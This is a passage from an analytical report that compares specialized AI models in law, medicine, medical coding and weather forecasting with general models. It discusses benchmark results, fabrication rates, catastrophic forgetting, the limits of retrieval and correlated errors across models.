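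Pereyra acknowledges that a model trained this way can adapt too closely to Harvey's benchmarks, scoring well on them but performing badly in a general assistant. A model trained to review takeover files may be worse at drafting an email, and Harvey can't easily fix such problems because it isn't allowed to look at what its customers do. Harvey therefore tests the models it trains as it would any other new model, using both software and people, before releasing them to customers.

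### Thomson-1.0: legal training with a broader aim

Thomson Reuters took a different approach in August 2026. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues describe Thomson-1.0-Large as a general-purpose model with extra attention to professional work, mainly law, tax and journalism. They hoped to improve it in those fields without the losses elsewhere that narrow training often causes. It is based on Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

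Thomson Reuters first changed the base model's political and ethical behaviour, using a public document of principles, and called the result Snowdon. It then pretrained the model further on selected text, trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning with rewards for research quality and accurate citations, among other things. Unlike Harvey, Thomson Reuters updated all of the model's weights. To limit forgetting, it mixed in material for older skills and tested small samples of those skills throughout training.

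The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in computing, about a sixth of FinGPT's estimate for training BloombergGPT. The whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, experts, outside partners and earlier experiments. Thomson Reuters expects to reuse most of that work for later models, but a company starting from nothing can expect to spend closer to $40 million than $450,000.

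### What Thomson gained and lost

Chen and colleagues ran the models in the table through the same tests with the same prompts. Scores are percentages.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-397B (base) | Snowdon-1.0-Large | Thomson-1.0-Large | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal average | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| Tax average | 81.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 | 86.3 |
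| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 | 78.2 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 | 82.8 |
| Average of all tests | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 | 79.5 |

Thomson beat its base model on all ten tests in the legal average. The largest gain was 15.1 points, on LAB. Without LAB, the average gain would be about 4 points instead of about 5, which is still a clear improvement and larger than most of the medical models' gains over their own base models.

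The LAB figures here are far above the all-pass rates on Vals AI's leaderboard, and appear to be shares of criteria met. Even on that measure, the two companies' results differ. Kimi K3 scored 83.7 in Thomson Reuters' test but met 93.5% of the criteria in Vals AI's. The companies used different harnesses and grading methods, so a Thomson score from one is not comparable with a Tenet score from the other.

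Thomson drew with Claude Opus 4.8 on the legal tests. Thomson scored higher on six of the ten, including summarizing and answering lawyers' real questions, while Opus led on the other four, including legal reasoning and contract understanding. Matching a leading proprietary model in law is impressive for a company with a few dozen engineers. But GLM-5.2, a general open-weight model released in June 2026, averaged 78.1 on the same tests without Thomson Reuters' training. Thomson Reuters could have got nearly the same legal score by switching to a newer base model. These results don't show how GLM-5.2 would score with that training, which Thomson Reuters could test in its next version.

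The losses matter more for reliability. Factuality, which includes SimpleQA's short factual questions, fell 2.5 points from the base model. Robustness, which Chen and colleagues count as a safety measure, fell 6.4 points, to 18 points below Opus. They write that coding is the only area with mild forgetting, but their table contradicts this, at least for individual tests.

At least with this method, changing the model's values seems to have been riskier than the legal training, which probably didn't cause these losses. Snowdon, the version with changed values, scored 4.5 points lower than Qwen on factuality and 24.5 points lower on robustness. Thomson scored higher than Snowdon on both, so the later stages, which include the legal training, seem to have recovered part of the loss. On LAB, Snowdon fell by 14 points, and the later stages more than made up for it.

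Results for the smaller model, Thomson-1.0-Small, support this reading. It has 35 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. It improved on its base model's average legal score (72.7 to 75.2), factuality (58.8 to 61.1) and robustness (48.7 to 56.3). A model can therefore gain legal skill without becoming less factual, though both sizes of the model got slightly worse at coding.

Chen and colleagues also claim broad improvement outside the target fields, but the evidence for this is thinner. Thomson-1.0-Large's average on the general tests rose from 73.5 to 76.7, mostly because its score on one measure, handling long documents, rose from 53.0 to 75.3. The base model's 53.0 is suspicious because the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B scored 73.8 on it. A technical problem may have lowered the larger model's score. The average gain on the other eight general measures is about 0.9 points.

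Thomson Reuters also compared complete systems, in more than 3,000 conversations that experts rated without knowing which system wrote each answer. On legal questions, the experts preferred Thomson to Claude Opus 4.8 in 63% of comparisons and Opus in 26%. On general questions, they preferred Thomson in 46% and Opus in 37%. However, Thomson could search Thomson Reuters' licensed legal databases and a Reuters news feed, while Opus could search only the web. Chen and colleagues describe this as a test of systems, not models. The databases probably explain much of the experts' preference, because the two models were level on the legal tests, where neither had such an advantage. Repeating the comparison with Opus given the same databases would measure their effect.

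## Narrow prediction tasks where specialized models lead

Harvey and Thomson Reuters trained their models to produce long documents, and the best general models did about as well. Specialized models lead more clearly on some narrower tasks, where each case has a short answer that people can check against a record or a measurement.

### Predicting what will happen to hospital patients

Some of the NYU researchers who rated general models above OpenEvidence have also built a specialized model that beats general ones, though on very different tasks. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on five tasks that help run a hospital. In each, a model reads a clinical note and chooses from a short list of answers. It predicts whether a patient will return within 30 days of leaving, whether the patient will die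 in hospital, how long the stay will last, and whether the insurer will reject the claim. It also estimates a standard score for chronic illness.

The team pretrained its models, called Lang1, from scratch on 80 billion tokens of NYU Langone's records and 627 billion tokens of web text. The version with 1 billion parameters cost about $180,000 in computing. The team then fine-tuned it on notes whose outcomes the hospital already knew, including 362,259 notes for the readmission task. The test notes come from 2024, after all the training data. Because the test notes are private, contamination is very unlikely, but outsiders can't repeat the test.

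Accuracy would be a poor measure here. Only about 11% of patients return within 30 days, so a model that always answered "no" would be right about 89% of the time. Jiang and colleagues instead use AUROC, which for readmission is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who returned than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 50%, and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

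In a revised version of the paper, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that the fine-tuned Lang1 averaged 85.2% over the five tasks. Without fine-tuning, the general models DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o averaged 72.5% and 59.5%. GPT-4o's score is probably too low because the team couldn't see the model's probabilities. On most tasks, they instead asked for ten answers per patient and counted them. For a yes-or-no question, this allows only 11 possible risk scores, so many patients tie.

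Lang1 had two advantages over these models: pretraining on hospital notes and fine-tuning on known outcomes. The 2025 version includes results that separate their effects. The table compares Lang1 with Llama 3.2 1B, a general model of about the same size, before and after fine-tuning on each task separately.

| Task (AUROC) | Llama, before | Llama, after | Lang1, before | Lang1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
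| Readmission | 56% | 72% | 48% | 77% |
| Death in hospital | 62% | 95% | 56% | 96% |
| Length of stay | 49% | 73% | 55% | 77% |
| Chronic illness score | 52% | 88% | 54% | 90% |
| Insurance denial | 38% | 85% | 43% | 87% |
| Average | 51% | 83% | 51% | 85% |

Before fine-tuning, both models performed at about the level of chance, so pretraining on hospital notes had not by itself taught Lang1 to predict these outcomes. Fine-tuning on known outcomes raised Llama's average by about 31 points and Lang1's by 34. Most of the improvement therefore came from fine-tuning, which a hospital could also do with a general model, and about three points came from pretraining on hospital notes.

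The revised paper's main comparison makes the pretraining look more valuable because it lists the fine-tuned Llama at only 72.4%. That figure appears to come from a Llama tuned on all five tasks at once, which lowered its score by about ten points. Tuning Lang1 the same way lowered its score by less than one point, a real benefit for a hospital that wants a single model for everything.

The paper also stresses that Lang1 beat a fine-tuned general model 70 times its size, which averaged 80.5%, but the small Llama in the table beat that model too. Because of memory limits, the team tuned the large model with low-rank adaptation in only some parts of the network, which probably lowered its score.

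Pretraining on hospital notes matters more when a hospital has few notes with known outcomes to train on. With 100 labelled notes, Lang1, which was pretrained on the hospital's own notes, scored 17.9 points higher than a Llama model further trained on published biomedical text, so the published text was evidently a poor substitute.

Predicting death was the exception among the five tasks. DeepSeek R1 scored 94.2% on it without fine-tuning, 1.7 points below Lang1, but it scored no more than 71.1% on any other task. Jiang and colleagues suggest that published case reports describe the warning signs of death. Public text presumably contains much less about which claims a New York insurer will reject.

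Giving a general model examples of similar patients may not close such gaps. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) reports that these examples reduced how often the models predicted death but did not improve their predictions.

The study tested no general model newer than DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, so the lead over general models may have narrowed since. The fine-tuned models also read only the first 512 tokens of each note, while the readmission notes average about 1,000 words. Longer inputs made no significant difference to models without fine-tuning, but Jiang and colleagues did not fine-tune any model on full notes. The task also did not need a large model, since Lang1 scored only slightly higher than NYUTron, a 109-million-parameter model the same group published in 2023.

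Lang1 predicted readmissions less accurately at a Boston hospital than at NYU, where it scored 77%. In Boston, it scored 66.4% after tuning on NYU notes and 67.7% after tuning on the Boston hospital's own notes. Llama did even worse there.

At NYU, the fine-tuned Lang1 was also well calibrated, but training on health records doesn't guarantee this. Stanford HAI's *Why zero shot clinical predictions are risky* warns that generative models trained on health records to simulate a patient's future still lack the calibration needed for clinical use.

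### Matching medical terms to standard codes

Doctors describe the same condition in many ways, so hospitals use standard vocabularies that give each concept a code. In SNOMED CT, one of the largest, pneumonia is 233604007. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested three general models on finding the medical terms in 68 hospital discharge summaries and giving the code for each.

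Fabrication is unusually easy to measure in medical codes because a program can check thousands of them against the official release in seconds. Judging whether a sentence in a medical answer is false may require expert knowledge, and graders may still disagree. Checking the release also separates invented codes from real codes for the wrong concept. The last digit of every SNOMED code is a check digit calculated from the others, so a model that invents a code will usually get that digit wrong. Nearly all the nonexistent codes in the study had an incorrect check digit.

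The table shows each system's F1 for finding and coding the terms, and two rates of nonexistent codes. The first rate counts every code a system gave, and the second counts each distinct code only once.

| System | F1 | Nonexistent, all codes | Nonexistent, different codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIRI (built for this task) | 77.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon Comprehend Medical | 22.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 10.9% | 24.9% |
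| GPT-5.2 | 55.4% | 13.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% | 17.8% | 34.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with retrieval | 22.6% | 0.003% | 0.02% |
| GPT-5.2 with retrieval | 18.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with retrieval | 22.1% | 0.003% | 0.02% |

KIRI, an open-source system, can't invent a code because it looks terms up in a dictionary. The general models write a code one token at a time, as Galactica wrote its references. Kalai and colleagues expect language models to make errors on facts that follow no pattern, and codes are facts of this kind. Even when one version of the test let a model answer with a row of zeros if it was unsure, between 19% and 55% of the distinct codes it gave did not exist.

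Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes but lowered F1 sharply. The software offered the model the five concepts whose names were most similar to the term, and if the right one wasn't among them, the model couldn't choose it. Many of the wrong choices were still close to the right concept. On a measure that gives partial credit for related concepts, retrieval raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 27.3% to 45.4%. A better search tool might improve accuracy without bringing back the invented codes.

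Wrong but real codes are a larger problem than nonexistent ones. When Born and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 exactly which phrases to code, about 45% of its codes were right, 14% did not exist, and the other 41% were real codes for something else. Even after deleting every nonexistent code, only about 52% of the remaining codes would be right (45 / 86).

KIRI's lead in F1 is less certain than its zero rate of fabrication, which depends only on whether the codes exist. The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system, and they used that system to relabel the documents. They acknowledge that this favours their own product, so the table omits that product. They also retrained KIRI on the new labels, while the general models saw no examples. Some codes counted as wrong may only be more or less specific than the official label.

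### Forecasting hurricanes and protein structures

Weather models learn from measurements instead of text. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of data on the global atmosphere and records of nearly 5,000 storms. It starts with the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the next state, and repeats this for up to 15 days. Forecasters can run it up to 1,000 times to see a range of possible storms. Its three-day forecasts for cyclones from 2023 and 2024 were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

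In live use during the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model's five-day forecasts of storm paths had errors up to 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The model only matched the center on storm strength, and a system that combines several models and corrects their biases did better than either.

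The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who also co-authored Google DeepMind's paper. But Brian McNoldy, a University of Miami researcher, reached a similar result for 2025. DeepMind's five-day forecasts missed by 165 nautical miles on average, while the main US weather model missed by about 360, according to heise online's *AI beats meteorologists*.

The model was more accurate on average, but not more reliable in every way. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest overall error, but its predicted path changed considerably from run to run. Franklin thought the center's official forecast settled on the right path sooner. The center adjusts its forecasts gradually, even though this makes them somewhat less accurate, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps changing.

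AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure, meaning where its atoms lie in space, from the sequence of its building blocks. It was trained on roughly 170,000 laboratory-measured structures from a public database. In a 2020 contest on structures that laboratories had not yet published, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, far ahead of the other entrants. It also estimates its confidence in each part of a structure, so biologists know which parts to distrust. OpenAI's general GPT-6 models can design proteins that bind to a target, but that doesn't show that they can predict structures this accurately.

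The tests compared the hurricane model with physics-based models, other AI weather models and human forecasters. They didn't include a language model, which would have been poorly suited to the task. WeatherNext divides the world into more than 600,000 squares, each 28 kilometres across and with its own temperature, wind and other values. A language model could call WeatherNext as a tool, because Google DeepMind has released its code and weights, but the accuracy would then come from WeatherNext. The language model could still misreport the forecast, as Kimi K3 did with Pop Mart's share price.

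### What favours a narrow model

One explanation for these wins is that the output had a fixed form and developers had thousands of right answers to learn from. Specialization doesn't seem to require private or non-text data. KIRI worked with text that other researchers can obtain, and the small fine-tuned models that beat GPT-4 at sorting financial headlines learned from public text. AlphaFold's structures were public too.

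Private data doesn't guarantee a large lead either, as the near-tie in predicting hospital deaths shows. Private data seems to help most when the pattern a model needs is missing from public text.

Some specialized systems have lost on tasks that seemed to suit them. Amazon Comprehend Medical, a medical tool with a fixed set of codes, did worse than all three general models working without retrieval, even though it got credit if any of its first five suggestions was right. Its F1 was 0.25% when only its first suggestion counted. It invented no codes, but it often chose a broader or narrower concept than the label. Some of its poor result may come from a mismatch in labelling style, because it had seen none of the 54,874 examples from which KIRI learned that style.

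Hurricane forecasting provides a clearer counterexample. In 2025 the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storm paths better than the centre's physics-based model, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) calls it "a total flop" on storm strength. A forecast based on the average behaviour of past storms would have predicted strength better. In August 2026 the centre added a correction that cut the strength error to a third of its previous size when tested on the 2025 storms. The same model could therefore predict one feature of a storm well and another badly, and its developers had to check and correct each one separately.

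Search is another exception. *Generalist embedding models are better at short-context clinical semantic search* (2024) found that general models matched short clinical texts by meaning better than specialized models did.

Fine-tuning on the task itself may matter more than pretraining on the field's text. When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both medical models and their general base models, the two mostly tied on clinical notes. Lang1 beat the fine-tuned Llama by only three points on average. A hospital with many thousands of known outcomes could therefore try fine-tuning an open general model before paying to pretrain its own.

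## Why specialized models won some comparisons and lost others

The table lists the main comparisons so far. "Current" general models date from about the same time as the specialized model, "later" ones are newer, and "products" are whole tools.

| Case | What was specialized | Comparison | Who ran it | More accurate | Less fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | Weights, from scratch | Current | Meta | Mixed | Not measured |
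| BloombergGPT at launch | Weights, from scratch | Current | Bloomberg | BloombergGPT | Not measured |
| BloombergGPT and GPT-4 | Weights, from scratch | Later | Li and colleagues | GPT-4 | Not measured |
| Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 | Weights | Current | Nori and colleagues | GPT-4 with Medprompt | Not measured |
| Seven medical models | Weights | Own base | Jeong and colleagues | Base model, or a tie | Not measured |
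| Four medical models | Weights | Current and later | Kim and colleagues | Not separated from fabrication | General models |
| ether0 | Weights | Current | FutureHouse | ether0 | Not measured |
| AstroSage 70B | Weights | Later | Lama and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Not measured |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Weights | Own base | OpenAI | GPT-Rosalind-5.5, mostly | Not measured |
| Tenet | Weights | Own base | Harvey | Tenet | Not measured |
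| Thomson-1.0-Large | Weights | Own base | Thomson Reuters | Thomson, in law | Base model, on a factuality score |
| Lang1 | Weights | Current | Jiang and colleagues | Lang1 | Does not apply |
| Two clinical tools | Product | Products | Vishwanath and colleagues | General models | No significant difference |
| OpenEvidence | Product | Products | Feng and colleagues | OpenEvidence, by preference | Not measured |
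| Legal tools, 2024 | Product | Products | Magesh and colleagues | Lexis+ AI | Legal tools, mainly Lexis+ AI |
| Legal tools, 2025 | Product | Products | Vals AI | About level | Not measured |
| KIRI | Product | Products | Born and colleagues | KIRI | KIRI |

Developers who tested their own specialized models nearly always reported that those models did better, perhaps partly because companies have little reason to publish unfavorable results. Few of the comparisons measured fabrication. Among those that did, only the legal tools and KIRI clearly beat the general models, and both looked up information while the general models did not. None of the comparisons shows that training a model's weights for a field reduced fabrication, although Thomson's smaller version gained about two points on factuality.

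Six mechanisms help to explain these results. Some rest on controlled experiments and others are inferences from the cases.

### General models already learned from the field's text

Jeong and colleagues suggest in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* that a general model trained further on medical articles may have already seen similar text, or even the same articles. This would explain why most of the medical models they tested tied with their base models or lost to them. It also fits the successes of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which gained most on unpublished laboratory protocols, and Lang1, which learned from hospital records that general models had presumably never seen. But the explanation remains an inference, because most developers don't disclose what their general models trained on.

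Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, further trained eight small Qwen models on a 9.5-billion-token corpus of German medical text from the web. They saved 18 versions of each model during training to track its effect. They tested each version on multiple-choice medical questions and used GPT-5-mini to compare its written answers with those of the original model.

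GPT-5-mini's preference for the trained models reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for accuracy on the medical questions. Ratings for clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, while ratings for factuality kept rising until the end, so for part of training the models sounded more expert than they were. The difference in speed was measured in six models and could be due to chance (p = 0.06), and no physician checked the answers. It is still a reason for caution about tests that measure only preference.

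The gains were modest, too. The most improved model, with 7 billion parameters, rose from a preference score of 0.26 to 0.46 against a general model twice its size, where 0.5 would mean the two were equally preferred. That might be good enough for a hospital with limited hardware, but a hospital that could run the larger model would have little reason to train the smaller one.

The timing of specialized training may be part of the problem. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that models benefited from seeing a field's text early in pretraining, and that continued pretraining could not fully replace this, even with general text mixed in. If that holds widely, results from continued pretraining underestimate how much the text can help. But only an organization that pretrains its own model can introduce the text that early.

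### A specialized model keeps its old base

A specialized model stays ahead of new general models only as long as its field training improves it more than general models have improved since its base model came out. That can change quickly, as it did for AstroSage. On the Olympiad problems, its astronomy training closed only about a sixth of the gap between the Llama model of its size and generation and GPT-5.5.

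Jeong and colleagues give a similar example from medicine. On a public medical leaderboard, the general model Llama 3 8B outscored a 70-billion-parameter medical model built on the older Llama 2. They also describe a cycle in which each better general model is soon followed by a medical version, which the next general model may then overtake.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the base model's age, because newer models also differ in size, budget and post-training. A cleaner test would give an old and a new base model the same domain training. Harvey has come close to this by training several open-weight models in turn, and each one improved. That suggests domain training still helps newer models but has to be repeated for each one, which favours companies that can afford it.

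Harvey has gone back to training its own models, even though Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS* had concluded that owning a fine-tuned legal model stopped mattering once general models beat Harvey's on BigLaw Bench.

### Fine-tuning on new facts can raise fabrication

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how specialization might increase fabrication. It tests what happens when fine-tuning teaches a model facts it did not learn in pretraining, using PaLM 2-S, a general model from Google, and short questions such as who founded a company or where a place is.

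The researchers first tested which questions the model could already answer. They asked each question with ten different prompts and, for each prompt, collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, which gave 170 answers per question. If none was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, fine-tuned the model on each set, and tested the resulting models on separate questions.

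The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. As it did learn them, it got worse at the separate questions. A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

Here *K* and *U* are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned to answer, as fractions of the training set. When *U* rises by 0.1, accuracy falls by about 0.8 points.

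Training on new facts also made the model less accurate on the facts it had previously answered most reliably. When training used only new facts and stopped once accuracy on practice questions peaked, the model still answered 96% of those earlier facts correctly. After 50 passes through the data, that fell to 56%. Stopping early therefore avoids most of the harm but leaves most of the new facts unlearned.

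Changing the training answers worked better. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model trained on the original set answered every test question and got 43% right. The model trained on the changed set answered 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right. Out of 100 questions, right answers fell from 43 to 36, but wrong ones fell from 57 to 22.

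Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and in Llama 3.1 8B. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew before fine-tuning peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Accuracy did not fall when they left out the unknown facts, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause.

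Training a model on new facts can make it less accurate about facts it already knew, either because it learns to guess when asked about things it doesn't know or because the new facts interfere with similar old ones. To test these explanations, researchers invented places and taught a model which country each was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points, while learning the same number about places with codes lowered it by at most 4. The facts in both sets were equally unfamiliar to the model, so the results favour interference. Medicine and law may be especially vulnerable because drug names and case names often resemble one another, though the experiment did not test either field.

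A model can largely avoid losing old facts as it learns new ones. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalizes a model for changing its predictions too much from those of an earlier version of itself. The model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty and lost only about 2 points on old ones. Low-rank adaptation, the low-compute method that FinLoRA used, helped much less.

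These experiments establish the mechanism for short factual questions, but it is uncertain whether the mechanism explains any case in the table. The older medical models that Kim and colleagues tested hallucinated more, though nobody has checked which facts were new to those models.

### Tests that reward guessing

Pretraining leaves a model with some errors, and Kalai and colleagues explain why later training often fails to remove them. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank. If a model has probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is:

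*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

The expected score from leaving a blank is 0, so answering always pays unless the model has no chance of being right. They propose subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold that the instructions state. The expected score from answering then becomes:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper misprints this as 2), and 9 points at 90%. Of the two imaginary tools in the first section, the more cautious one scores higher when the threshold is above about 76%.

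Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tests that developers of specialized models often cite, such as MedQA, have the same flaw.

The arithmetic is certain, but the claim that such scoring causes much of the fabrication in real models is an inference. Two experiments do show that training can change the behaviour. Gekhman and colleagues got fewer wrong answers by training on "I don't know", and Harvey's Review Table model learned to abstain during its training. The incentive helps explain why better sources and vocabulary didn't end fabrication, but not why one kind of model would beat the other, since developers of general and specialized models both face it.

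### Retrieval helps when the document is right and relevant

The legal tools and KIRI show that a specialized product can gain from looking things up. But a model also has to determine when to rely on what it finds. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this with 1,294 questions on subjects including drug doses, news and Olympic records. Six models each answered first from memory and then with a document, in which the researchers had sometimes changed the correct answer to a wrong one.

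The table shows what three of the models did when memory and document disagreed and only one was right.

| Model | Memory right, document wrong: kept the right answer | Memory right, document wrong: copied the error | Memory wrong, document right: used the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Models were more likely to repeat a document's error when it was plausible than when it was absurd. GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 milligrams. It gave the correct answer, 30, when the document contained that figure. It also adopted an incorrect figure of 45 from the document, but went back to 20 when the document's figure was 300. Models were also more likely to follow a document when they had little confidence in their own answer.

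These rates suggest why retrieval might help a weak model more than a strong one. Let *q* be the share of questions the model gets right from memory and *w* the share of documents that are wrong. Assume that a right document never spoils a right answer. For GPT-4o, retrieval then raises accuracy only if:

0.903 × (1 − *q*) × (1 − *w*) > 0.673 × *q* × *w*

Retrieval improves a model's accuracy when it corrects more answers than it spoils. If GPT-4o knows half the answers, retrieval helps until about 57% of the documents are wrong. If it knows 90%, retrieval does harm once about 13% are wrong. Claude Opus resisted errors better, so its limit at 90% is about 19%. The models date from 2024 and the errors were artificial, so current products will have different limits, but a specialized product should still need a more accurate library to improve on general models as they learn more.

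A reliable source isn't enough if the software retrieves the wrong passage from it. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) gave models MedQA questions along with passages from Harrison's, a standard medical textbook. Most models did worse, with changes in accuracy ranging from −10.3% to +1.9%. Some of the same researchers later ran the NYU comparison of clinical tools.

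The main experiment added an irrelevant sentence to each question. In one question, a patient with a urinary infection joked that a novel's plot was "as twisted as a single-stranded DNA". GPT-4o took this as a clue and wrongly chose a virus with single-stranded DNA. Such sentences lowered accuracy by up to 17.9%. With this kind of distraction, accuracy fell by an average of 3.8% for proprietary general models, 10.9% for open general models and 10.0% for open medical models.

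Medical fine-tuning made no significant difference overall to how well models handled distracting sentences, though one medical version of Llama 3 8B did better than its base. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025) found a similar pattern with neurosurgery questions, as every model lost accuracy whatever its training. The distracting sentences were less realistic than most of what appears in a patient's record, and all the questions were multiple choice. Still, both studies cast doubt on whether medical training teaches a model to ignore irrelevant information.

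Experiments show both benefits and harms from retrieval, but they don't show how much either contributed to the results for OpenEvidence or UpToDate.

### Narrow training can erode other skills

Training a model for one field can weaken its existing abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *CPR for LLMs* (Ki, Nam and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned specialist models lost between 3.4% and 14.5% of their general capability. The losses can be much larger when a model learns several subjects in succession. *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a worst case in which a small Qwen model lost 42.4 points.

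Continued pretraining seems to do less damage. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found little to moderate forgetting in versions of Qwen 2.5 specialized for coding and mathematics, with more in the mathematics models. Giving the models a few examples in the prompt recovered part of the loss, so they still had some of the knowledge, but it was harder to draw out and they had become worse at following instructions.

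A specialized model that forgets general skills can do worse even on tasks in its field. In the comparisons by Jeong and colleagues, several medical models lost medical tests because they ignored the requested answer format. Forgetting probably explains some of those losses, but it can't explain why specialized models lost to much newer general models on difficult problems in their own field.

Larger models forgot less in that study. *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, however, cites earlier work in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. The two results come from different kinds of training, so a developer can't assume that a larger model will forget less.

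Developers have several ways to limit the damage:

- Ki and colleagues kept the base model and switched to the specialist only for the tokens where it was needed, about a third of them. The general loss fell to at most 0.5%, and performance in the field improved.
- Liu and colleagues rewrote the new training material as procedures the model already knew, which cut their worst loss from 42.4 points to 7.1.
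- Doll and colleagues averaged the weights of each trained model with those of the original, and found no catastrophic forgetting on general tests.

Tenet's scores on legal knowledge also held steady after its training, according to Fireworks, which helped to train it. Thomson lost some coding ability despite precautions. Experiments have directly shown that forgetting is a risk, but how much a model forgets depends heavily on how the developer trains it. Tests limited to the model's specialty would miss most of this loss.

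## Where safety and reliability work should concentrate

A specialized product can fail because of the general model underneath it, the training that adapted that model, the software around it, or weak testing before release. Developers, funders and regulators can't work equally hard on all four, and the kind of evidence differs for each.

### General models and the errors they share

Work on general models would reach the most users. Harvey built Tenet on Kimi K3, Thomson Reuters built Thomson on a Qwen model, and Bloomberg and Doctorina use general models directly. If Moonshot made Kimi's next version less likely to invent facts, every company building on it would probably benefit somewhat.

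These companies also inherit the same faults. Suppose a hospital puts each question to three tools, and each tool is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on about one question in 8,000 (0.05³). If they share a base model and fail on the same questions, the figure could be as high as one in 20.

Real models fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two tools with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

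both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

*ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Gorbett and colleagues measured it for 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured it for 15 models on exam questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers models that judge which of two answers is better. The table's last column applies the formula to two tools from different families that are each wrong 5% of the time.

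| Task | *ρ*, same family or provider | *ρ*, different ones | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging claims | 0.36 | 0.26 | 1.5% |
| Mixed exam questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 2.4% |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.1% |
| Comparing two answers | 0.40 (Gemini only) | 0.42 | 2.2% |

If two models from different companies each had a 5% error rate and their errors were independent, they would fail together 0.25% of the time. Because their errors are correlated, they would fail together about six to ten times as often. This estimate assumes that the correlations would stay the same at that error rate, which these studies did not test.

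Switching to another model family also made little difference in the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues. They read the models' verdicts with probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the switch reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with a second type the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

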